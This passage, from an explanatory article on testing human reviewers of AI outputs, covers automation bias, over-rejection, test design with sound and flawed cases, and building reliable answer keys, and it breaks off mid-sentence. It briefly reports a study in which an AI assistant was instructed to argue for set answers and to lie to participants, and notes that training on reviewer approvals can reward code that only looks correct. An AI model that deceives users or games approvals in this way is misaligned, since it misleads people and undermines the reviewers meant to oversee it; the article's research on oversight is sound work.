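# Evaluating Human Reviewers of AI Outputs: Test Design, Automation Bias and Over-Rejection

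## What reviewers of AI outputs decide, and the two ways they fail

A reviewer of AI outputs is a person who decides, before anyone relies on an output, whether to accept, reject or correct it. Reviewers can fail by accepting outputs that contain errors or by rejecting outputs that were fine. Psychologists began studying both failures well before modern AI, in aircraft cockpits and other automated workplaces, and much of the vocabulary dates from that work.

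A programmer at an online shop asks an AI coding tool to fix a discount code that customers say sometimes counts twice. A few minutes later, the tool returns a forty-line change across three files, with a short description and passing tests. The programmer can merge it into the shop's software, send it back, or repair it by hand before merging. The change may fix the double discount but break refunds, and a quick look won't show whether it does. To find out, the programmer has to read the code, run it and know something about how refunds work, and eleven more changes are waiting. A radiologist signing an AI-drafted report faces much the same decision, as does a contractor checking machine-made labels on photographs or a clerk whose AI agent needs permission before it makes a payment.

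### Four outcomes and two rates

An output is flawed if the reviewer ought to reject or correct it, and sound if the reviewer ought to accept it. Correcting an output counts here as rejecting it, since the reviewer did not let it through as it stood. Suppose the programmer reviews 100 changes, of which 20 are flawed:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed output (20)** | Miss: 5 | Catch: 15 |
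| **Sound output (80)** | Correct acceptance: 72 | False rejection: 8 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed cases that the reviewer rejects, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so one can't be calculated from the other. The formal measures of a reviewer's skill and leaning use both rates.

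Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu use the same grid in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, but call the miss "overreliance" and the false rejection "under-reliance". They note that most research of this kind assumes that somebody knows the right answer and that an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Both assumptions hold less well for generative AI. For example, a change that fixes the discount but leaves a confusing variable name can't be placed in either row until someone decides how bad a fault has to be to count.

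### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting or overlooking an error because an automated system produced it or failed to flag it, when the reviewer would otherwise have done better. A reviewer who misses a flaw so well hidden that nobody would find it has therefore not shown automation bias. To establish bias, a tester needs to know how the same people, or comparable ones, judge the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

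The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, especially the work of psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with NASA's Ames Research Center. Airlines were installing cockpit computers that monitored the aircraft and advised the crew, hoping to reduce human error. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers described automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. The pilots also tended to remember confirming cues that had never appeared, so reviewers' own accounts of what they checked should be treated with caution.

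*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, separates two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The programmer at the online shop makes a commission error by merging an AI change that deletes a failing test as "outdated", although the specification shows that the test was right. The programmer makes an omission error by not checking a change that exposes customers' addresses because an automated security scanner raised no warning about it.

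Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested the idea by comparing error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's NASA report gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor, which announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

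Over 100 events, the monitor gave no prompt for six and a wrong directive for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on their screen. This second result has no comparison group, because students without the monitor received no directives from it.

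According to the published abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the monitor outperformed those with it. But the totals in the NASA report are higher with the monitor, at 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 without. Both can be true if the abstract refers to the events on which the monitor failed. The monitor helped a great deal on the 88 events it handled correctly. An airline could reasonably install such a monitor, knowing that it causes some errors, and still get more correct responses overall.

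A single miss proves little about the reviewer who made it. Passi and colleagues cite an example from Fok and Weld, who imagine a person who has historically been right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong, they miss the error, but their strategy was sensible. Fok and Weld would grade that strategy by whether the person relied on the AI where it could be expected to do better. That seems fair to the individual, but an organisation that employs reviewers to find rare bad cases will still want to know the catch rate.

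### Over-rejection

The opposite failure, over-rejection, has attracted less attention in discussions of human oversight. It means rejecting sound outputs more often than the evidence and the consequences of error justify. Some false rejections result from reasonable caution, and a programmer who reviews code for hospital infusion pumps should reject more sound changes than one who reviews code for a shop's banner. Reflexive rejection is the extreme case, in which the reviewer rejects an output without examining its content, perhaps on seeing that an AI wrote it.

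Parasuraman and Riley (1997) drew a similar distinction for automation in general, between misuse, which is overreliance, and disuse, which is neglect or underuse. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one. An operator who stops responding is right that most of the alarms are false, but will also ignore the real ones.

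The second idea is algorithm aversion, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) define in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* as the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. They cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

Neither disuse nor algorithm aversion is quite the same as over-rejection by a reviewer. Disuse concerns whether people use a system at all, and algorithm aversion concerns whose judgement they prefer, while a reviewer has a particular output to inspect. Past experience still matters. A programmer who has received a string of broken changes from an AI tool has good reason to check the next one more carefully, but this habit becomes over-rejection if the tool has since improved and the programmer keeps sending back sound work.

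### Reviewing an output is not the same as taking advice

Experiments on people and AI mostly use one of two tasks, and writers often quote results from one as if they came from the other. In a review task, the person decides whether the AI's finished work passes. In an advice task, the person has a decision to make and the AI offers an opinion on it. In a common version of the advice task, participants give an answer, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people take good advice and how often they keep a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. Passi and colleagues describe the second of these measures, called "correct self-reliance".

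The programmer at the online shop never wrote their own fix, so they have no first answer to stick with. Rejection also has different consequences, because a client who disregards an adviser already has a decision, while a reviewer who rejects a change still needs a working one and may have to write it. And a participant choosing between "benign" and "malignant" has only two options to weigh, whereas the flaw in a forty-line change could be on any line, or a necessary line could be missing.

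The difficulty of a review depends heavily on what the output contains. Passi and colleagues repeat another of Fok and Weld's examples, in which an AI must decide whether a path leads through a maze. If the AI answers only "yes", the reviewer has to solve the maze to check it. If it also draws the path, the reviewer can check the answer within seconds by following the line. Long, fluent outputs can make review harder, because people tend to treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy when checking is laborious.

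All this makes it hard to apply a number measured on one task to the other, and even the direction of the difference is uncertain. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, which would make them look more resistant to AI than they would be as reviewers. They may also have done the thinking that a reviewer skips. Skitka's flight simulation was closer to advice than to review, since the students had their own instruments and acted on the events themselves. Many real jobs are near the boundary between advice and review. A radiologist is taking advice when reading a scan with an AI's marks on it and then writing the report, but is reviewing when signing a report that the AI wrote.

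### Why organisations need to test reviewers

Many organisations rely on human approval to stop AI errors before they do harm. How well this works depends on how many of the errors reviewers catch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, and cites incidents in which systems failed and their users did not notice or step in.

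Developers also collect people's verdicts on model outputs and train models to produce more of what people approved, so one reviewer's error can affect outputs that the reviewer never sees. If reviewers pass code that looks tidy but does the wrong thing, training rewards similar code, and if they reject sound work, training pushes the model away from it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's online edition, *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, includes a duty to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

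The duty does not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the section of the Act that contains Article 14. That section will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety legislation in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

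Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, and that the drafting history contains little explanation for this. They suggest that the choice may reflect a preference for human autonomy, under which wrongly overruling an AI is less bad than wrongly following it. They also warn that this choice could lead a provider anxious to comply to design a system that nudges overseers towards rejecting its outputs, for instance by attaching doubts to them. The organisation using the system and the people subject to its decisions would then be harmed by the false rejections.

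Enforcement looks difficult too. The Act places the duty on the provider, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, staffing and much of the training. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that automation bias caused it. Often nobody can establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which the provider's fairness rule requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The output breaks the rule, but with numbers this small an overseer might reasonably consider it fair, and a court would struggle to call the approval an error.

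Laux and Ruschemeier think an empirical test of each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the expense on every high-risk system. For now, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention.

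## Why a test needs cases where acceptance is correct

A test made entirely of flawed outputs can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from one who rejects everything. An organisation worried about automation bias might still use only flawed outputs, because counting how many are rejected is the simplest way to test reviewers, and they can only accept an error where there is one.

Suppose the online shop collects forty AI-written changes that later broke something, and asks its programmers to review them. One programmer reads every line, runs the code and rejects all forty. Another decides beforehand to reject everything. Both score 100%. If the shop swaps twenty of the flawed changes for sound ones, the careful programmer still scores 100% and the other drops to 50%.

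| Share of verdicts that are correct | 40 flawed | 40 sound | 20 flawed, 20 sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |

### One rate, two unknowns

Few real reviewers reject everything, but the same problem affects milder cases. A catch rate depends both on how well a reviewer tells flawed outputs from sound ones and on how ready the reviewer is to reject when unsure. A crude model shows why one number can't reveal both. Say that a reviewer recognises a case for what it is with probability *k*, and otherwise guesses, rejecting with probability *g*. Then:

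- catch rate = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*
- false-rejection rate = (1 − *k*)*g*

A test with only flawed cases measures only the catch rate. A catch rate of 80% fits a reviewer who recognises 80% of cases and accepts the rest (*k* = 0.8, *g* = 0). It also fits one who recognises 60% and rejects half of the others at random (*k* = 0.6, *g* = 0.5), and one who recognises nothing and rejects 80% of outputs at random (*k* = 0, *g* = 0.8). On sound cases, these three would have false-rejection rates of 0%, 20% and 80%. Subtracting the false-rejection rate from the catch rate gives *k*, so adding sound cases makes it possible to tell these reviewers apart, at least within the model. Real reviewers don't fit the model so neatly, and the usual measures of skill and leaning, d′ and c, make different assumptions.

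Researchers who study reliance on AI include the same requirement in their definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, adopts a definition under which people must be able to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) requires people to rely on helpful advice and resist unhelpful advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines under-reliance as the fraction of cases with a correct AI answer in which the user first disagrees and then does not switch to it. This fraction is undefined on a test where every AI answer is flawed, because the test has no cases with a correct answer.

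### What a one-sided test rewards

If the shop picks its reviewers by their scores on forty broken changes, it may pick the programmer who rejects everything. If it pays a bonus for each rejection, that programmer earns the maximum and finishes long before a careful reviewer. The scores also can't show whether training has taught people to find bugs, because a course that makes them suspicious of all AI code will raise their scores just as much.

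The best evidence that this happens comes from research on misinformation, where people judge news items instead of AI outputs. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) objected to studies that show participants only false content. Someone who believes few false headlines may believe few headlines of any kind. They added that an intervention that lowers belief in all news can do net harm, since people see far more true news than false.

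Studies of the game Bad News illustrate the problem. The game shows players weakened examples of misinformation tricks in the hope of building resistance. Basol and colleagues had participants rate 18 false tweets and only three true ones, and concluded that the game made people better at spotting misinformation techniques. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 24 false and eight true tweets. In this version, 353 students rated the tweets, played either Bad News or Tetris, and rated the tweets again.

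Among those who played Bad News, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, much as in the original study, but belief in the true tweets also fell, by 0.51. The players had become more sceptical but showed no improvement in telling true tweets from false ones. If the test had included only false tweets, the game would have looked like a clear success.

Not everyone accepts that such games mainly breed suspicion. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a recent meta-analysis in which this kind of training improved discernment overall. It also suggests that the added scepticism could come from study design, such as using more false items than true ones. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a later test with Indian participants, found no significant change in either discrimination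 or leaning once the researchers balanced which headlines appeared before and after the game. But *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The dispute is still open, and tests with only false items could not help resolve it, because they cannot distinguish better discernment from greater suspicion.

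Penalties can also change how readily people reject something. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing, describes an experiment by Canfield and colleagues in which harsher consequences led people to treat more emails as phishing. This lowers the chance of falling for an attack but produces more false alarms. General distrust doesn't guarantee that people will spot a particular error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study in which a warning about AI as a source lowered participants' trust in AI, but specific AI-generated falsehoods influenced their reasoning as much as before.

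A test made only of sound outputs has the opposite problem, because it rewards reviewers for accepting everything. A programmer who merges every change unread would score 100%, and a company could make its review software look better by making approval easier. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether correct or not, without improving the joint performance of person and AI. A test with only correct recommendations would have made those explanations look like an improvement.

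### What all-flawed designs can measure

Researchers sometimes have good reason to show people only wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether the mere availability of an AI answer makes people less willing to admit ignorance. This is hard to establish in ordinary use, because it is sensible to follow advice that is usually good. They therefore asked about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got such questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models often answered the same questions correctly, although all three that the researchers checked failed on the vehicle.

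Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six of these questions, some with access to the AI and some without, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time and people with it 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Where no money was at stake, people without the AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it.

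This design works because it has a comparison group without the AI. A participant who ignored the AI completely should have done about as well as that group, so the wrong answers caused the fall to 9.2%. The experiments can therefore show how much harm bad advice does, but not whether anyone can tell bad advice from good.

In three of the five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the fourth experiment, payment reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised correct answers among those with access from 11% to 16%. The researchers conclude, probably correctly, that payment made people more willing to override the AI. But people may have done so because they thought harder about each answer or because they had become warier of AI in general. Either would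 raise scores when the AI is nearly always wrong, but general wariness would have lowered them if the AI had usually been right.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used wrong answers for a different purpose. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, and to lie if that helped. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record, and the fifth tested how much influence it had.

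In the third of their four experiments, the assistant was right in all four early conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. It then argued against each participant's most confident correct answer. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant persuaded 67% if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Among those who did not, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the last argument was wrong for everyone, the researchers could isolate the effect of the track record and the feedback.

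But the drop to 21% doesn't show that people had learned to detect bad arguments, because someone who has been told four times that an assistant is wrong can reject its fifth answer without reading it. Other participants in the same experiment saw only a one-line hint stating an answer. With feedback, 25% of them followed the final hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% if the earlier hints had been wrong. They had no argument to examine, so they must have been judging the source.

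The other three experiments could test how well people told correct arguments from wrong ones, because the assistant's final argument was correct about half the time. In the first, which used questions that participants were unsure about, the argument persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. People did better on questions where they started out confident. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a true argument had an advantage over a false one of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, and about one point among people who were 50% confident. Both estimates required a test that included correct arguments as well as wrong ones.

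Neither study can show how often people go wrong in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what people do when it is right. For the film experiments, we can assume an invented score of 90% for people with access to the AI on questions it got right, and assume that people working alone would still score 27.5% on those questions. Access would then raise overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 23% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the assistant argued for answers it had been told to defend, whereas most AI errors are unintended, and the participants had no money at stake. Both studies concern advice, so their percentages don't measure how often people reviewing finished work catch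 errors.

### Objections

Rejecting a correct AI output can do harm, even when the stakes are high. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, though researchers have studied it less. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that only misses matter for community health workers in India, whose work is high-stakes. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This is a sound reason to weigh misses more heavily, provided the fallback is good.

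A test needs sound cases even when misses are weighted very heavily. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a catch rate of 90% and a false-rejection rate of 10% lets through five flawed outputs and rejects 95 sound ones. Rejecting everything would prevent those five misses but add 855 false rejections, or 171 for each miss prevented. If one miss is worse than 171 false rejections, the organisation should stop using the AI and save the cost of the reviewer. Otherwise, it needs to know the false-rejection rate. Guay and colleagues accept that a researcher may care only about belief in false content, but they want researchers to record that aim, and the weight given to each kind of error, before the study begins.

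A more practical worry is that every sound case takes up expert time that could have gone to another flawed one, which makes the catch rate less precise. For a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80%, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way with forty flawed cases and roughly 18 with twenty. But only sound cases provide information about false rejections, and even ten will expose a reviewer who rejects everything. Detecting smaller differences takes many more sound cases. Graham and colleagues increased the number of true tweets because three were too few to show reliably whether the game affected true and false tweets differently.

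A sound case is one that the reviewer ought to accept under a stated standard, even though nobody can certify a complex output as faultless. A forty-line change may contain a bug that no expert has noticed, but the shop already merges imperfect code every day. Even a simple question about the colour of a cartoon turtle needs such a standard, and Marcoccia and colleagues accepted green, brown or blue. Some labels will still be wrong, but if one in twenty supposedly sound changes hides a serious bug, a perfect reviewer will appear to have a false-rejection rate of 5%, which is easy to tell from the 100% of a reviewer who rejects everything. If no output could count as sound, the right policy would be to reject everything, and there would be no reason to test reviewers.

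Finally, an organisation's live records don't reveal its false-rejection rate on their own. The shop's records will show that a programmer rejected 20 of the last 100 changes, but not how many of those 20 were sound. The programmer may have found exactly the 20 flawed changes or picked 20 at random. Customers may eventually report a bad change that went live, but nobody complains about a good one that the programmer rejected. The shop can estimate the rate if experts re-examine a sample of the rejected changes and a sample of the accepted ones, since the rate is the share of all sound changes that were rejected. This method also depends on sound cases, but the experts identify them after the programmer's review.

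### How far the argument goes

An evaluation therefore needs sound cases, but they need not make up half of it. The shop's test is split evenly only to keep the arithmetic simple. The best share is a separate question, partly because people may become more or less inclined to reject depending on how often flaws turn up. Whatever the share, the shop should report the catch rate and the false-rejection rate separately, because on a test with 36 flawed changes and four sound ones, a programmer who rejects everything still gets 90% of the verdicts right.

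Not every part of an evaluation needs sound cases. The shop could use a batch of flawed changes to compare how often programmers catch security holes and calculation errors, as long as the same programmers also review sound changes under the same conditions. It should mix sound and flawed changes, or at least not reveal which batch is which, because programmers who know that every change in a batch is flawed can reject them all without looking. Similarly, Jones and colleagues left correct final arguments out of their third experiment to keep enough participants in each group, and relied on their other three experiments to compare true arguments with false ones.

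## Building cases with known answers

The online shop's new test has twenty flawed changes and twenty sound ones, and somebody has to establish which are which before any programmer sees them. Mistakes in this answer key make people's scores wrong. If the test's builders overlook a bug, a programmer who spots it and rejects the change is recorded as making a false rejection.

### Deciding what counts as acceptable

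The builders should write down the standard first, because two careful people can understand a change equally well and still disagree about whether it should pass. For the discount fix, the shop might require that each code counts once, refunds still work and no other prices change, and specify that variable names don't matter. Reviewers need to see the same standard.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by AI models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers had an unusually clear standard for the known answers. They called an assertion correct if it never raised an error on a right result, and incorrect if it did so even once. Three of them independently checked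 every assertion, and they dropped three functions as ambiguous. This left 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones.

Some outputs are correct but poor. For example, an assertion that a sorting function returns its items in order is true, but it would still pass if the function lost half of them. Kaufman and colleagues therefore asked both whether the assertion was correct and how completely it described the function's behaviour. The shop could do the same, taking the verdict from the first question and collecting complaints about style in the second. If it can ask only one question, the written standard has to specify whether a mediocre change passes. Leaving out borderline cases is simpler, but it makes the test easier than the reviewers' actual work.

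Even well-known benchmarks can use the wrong criteria for a correct answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for AI models, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some hidden tests enforced requirements missing from the task description, or details that nobody had asked for. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. If these tests were used to label cases for reviewers, the overly strict ones would label sound changes as flawed, and the loose ones would label flawed changes as sound.

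### Natural errors and inserted ones

Test builders can get flawed cases by collecting errors an AI made on its own or by inserting errors into good outputs. Natural errors are more realistic, but usable ones can be scarce. Kaufman and colleagues started with AI-written assertions for 164 functions and found only 29 functions with both a suitable correct assertion and a suitable incorrect one.

The natural errors that a test builder knows about are also a biased sample, because somebody has already found them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used both natural and inserted bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The natural bugs came from answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors inserted the others and tried to make them subtle. On average, the inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe, but they did not follow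 the model's usual pattern of errors. A test built from bugs that reviewers once caught will probably overstate how well the next reviewers can find errors. The shop's collection of changes that later broke something is biased the other way, because its programmers let every one of them through.

The difficulty of the cases also affects what a reviewer's score means. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined 73,785 faulty AI-written programs, found that most of the faults were easy to expose, and kept the harder ones for its evaluation. Hard cases help separate strong reviewers from weak ones, but estimating the catch rate in ordinary work requires a representative sample of errors.

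Inserting flaws lets the builder control their type, place and severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers and not people, used one clean and three altered copies of each scientific paper. Each altered copy normally had four errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general content. Across the three copies, each type appeared once in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. The researchers acknowledge that this mix may not match the errors in real papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, has the same limitation. Its 100 planted errors included omissions, which all the systems struggled to find. A test built only by altering what is already on the page will not include that kind of flaw.

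*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that bugs in AI-written code generally differ from those in human code, so an engineer who inserts the mistakes that engineers make may test reviewers on the wrong kinds of bugs. Copying the pattern of a documented AI error into a new output is safer.

The builder knows where an inserted flaw is, which makes the label more certain, but still has to confirm that the flaw does harm. If the insertion breaches nothing in the standard, the case is sound but labelled as flawed. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent insert bugs into machine-learning projects to create repair tasks for other AI agents, then worked out which bugs reduced the program's performance.

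A test can include both natural and inserted errors if it reports a separate catch rate for each. Results on natural errors are a better guide to how reviewers will do at work, and results on inserted errors show more clearly which kinds of flaw they miss.

### Matched pairs

Inserting errors also allows matched pairs, in which some reviewers see a verified output intact and others see it with a single alteration. Suppose ten programmers review the correct discount fix and three reject it, while ten others review it with a refund bug added and seven reject it. The catch rate is 70%, but 30% rejected the fix without the bug, so the bug accounts for about 40 percentage points, subject to chance differences between the groups. No programmer should see both versions of a change, because comparing them would reveal the bug, but each can review some changes intact and others altered.

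Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, sets out a protocol for building such pairs. Lavinda tested ChatGPT, rather than people, as a judge of laboratory results, but the method of building cases carries over to human reviewers. The sound case was a report on making adipic acid in a teaching laboratory, whose data and calculations had a documented answer. It started with 2.75 millilitres of cyclohexene and reported a yield of 55.5%. Under the protocol, each flawed version should differ from the sound case by exactly one fact. One version changed the millilitres to litres. Another raised the mass of the product until the yield came to 121%.

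Each version went to ChatGPT in a fresh conversation with three prompts in turn: a neutral request to evaluate the results, a message saying that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and a request for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT detected three of the five flaws after the first prompt and all five after the second. But after the second prompt it also raised speculative doubts about the sound report, and after the third it called the melting point "almost too good".

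In the case with litres, ChatGPT first produced a coherent analysis based on the absurd quantity and reported a yield of 51.2%. It later identified the unit error but still got the corrected calculation wrong. A scorer should therefore record whether a flaw was found separately from whether it was repaired. Lavinda ran each case only once, which is too little to show how well ChatGPT does in general.

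The pilot also shows how easily the two versions in a pair can differ in more than the intended error. The version with a wrong melting point also described the product as pure, and a reviewer could object to that claim alone. Lavinda recommends keeping a line-by-line comparison of the two texts for every pair, which would expose extra changes like this one. The record should also include the calculation behind the reference answer, the range of acceptable answers, a rating of the case's ambiguity, and who verified it and when.

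Looser pairs are useful too. Kaufman and colleagues' two assertions for a function usually differed in more than one respect, but comparing them still shows whether programmers rejected the incorrect assertion more often than the correct one. For a function named match_parens, 82% of programmers rejected the incorrect assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one. For another, which lists the elements that two lists share, 10% rejected the incorrect assertion and 8% the correct one. In both cases, the programmers showed almost no ability to tell the correct assertion from the incorrect one, although each assertion received only about fourteen judgements on average.

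### Certifying a sound case

The builders can prove that a change is flawed by finding a single input that breaks refunds, but ordinary testing can't show that a change is sound because it can't rule out every such input.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. When the researchers generated further tests, 29.6% of the fixes behaved differently from the reference fix. Such a fix can still be correct, because the reference may contain incidental choices. People examined 77 of the suspicious fixes, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. Someone who had to label all 77 either correct or incorrect would have had to guess on about two-thirds of them, so the answer key needs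 an "uncertain" label.

Adding tests helps, but it can also introduce errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 problems and found that for 53 of them, the new tests required behaviour specific to the reference fix, so they may reject a correct alternative.

A formal proof can cover every input that a specification allows. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 problems and reports counterexamples to about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 fixes that had passed every hidden test. But a proof can't guarantee that the specification matches what the person who reported the problem wanted.

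For the shop, "sound" therefore has to mean that a documented search found no breach of the standard. Two engineers could each try to break the change without seeing each other's notes, focusing on refunds, empty baskets and expired codes. A human-written fix that the shop already uses needs the same search before it can serve as a sound case. This search takes more expert time than confirming a known bug, and the budget should allow for it.

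The search will miss some defects. McAleese and colleagues report that their AI critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". The shop should therefore ask programmers to give a reason for each rejection. If someone rejects a supposedly sound change and points to a real fault, experts should relabel or drop the case for everybody, including those who accepted it. They should also re-examine some sound cases that nobody rejected, because checking only the rejected ones favours the programmers who reject most.

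Reviewers' reasons for rejecting flawed cases also matter. A programmer may reject a change over an imaginary problem and overlook the inserted one, or may find a second, natural bug that the builders missed. The catch rate counts all these rejections, but the shop can also report how many were based on a real fault.

### Keeping the AI out of the reference answer

Having people check the AI's own labels saves expert time, but it creates the answer key by the same process that the test is supposed to examine.

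In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured the effect on a subjective task. Five people labelled the themes in each of 200 quotes from community conversations, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and avoiding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who reviewed its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Experts were also susceptible in *The LLM Effect* (2024), where their agreement with an AI averaged 43.9% when they worked without its suggestions and 71.5% when they had them.

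In a test of reviewers, this contamination can hide automation bias completely. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, but the people preparing the answer key see the AI's verdicts and overlook eight of the flaws. The key then lists 12 flawed outputs and 88 sound ones. A perfect reviewer rejects all 20, and eight of those rejections are scored as false. A reviewer who misses only those eight flaws gets a perfect score.

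OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used a better order. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own judgement from the task, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the AI's analysis.

A related risk arises when the answer key comes from the same source as the AI's training labels, because reviewers may then get credit for repeating errors that the AI learned. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of key matters. They asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI classifier and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The classifier had learned from other images in the same public repository, and the repository's labels served as the first key. For the second key, a radiologist and two radiology residents graded the X-rays without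 seeing the labels, the AI's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. After discussion, the panel placed 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased.

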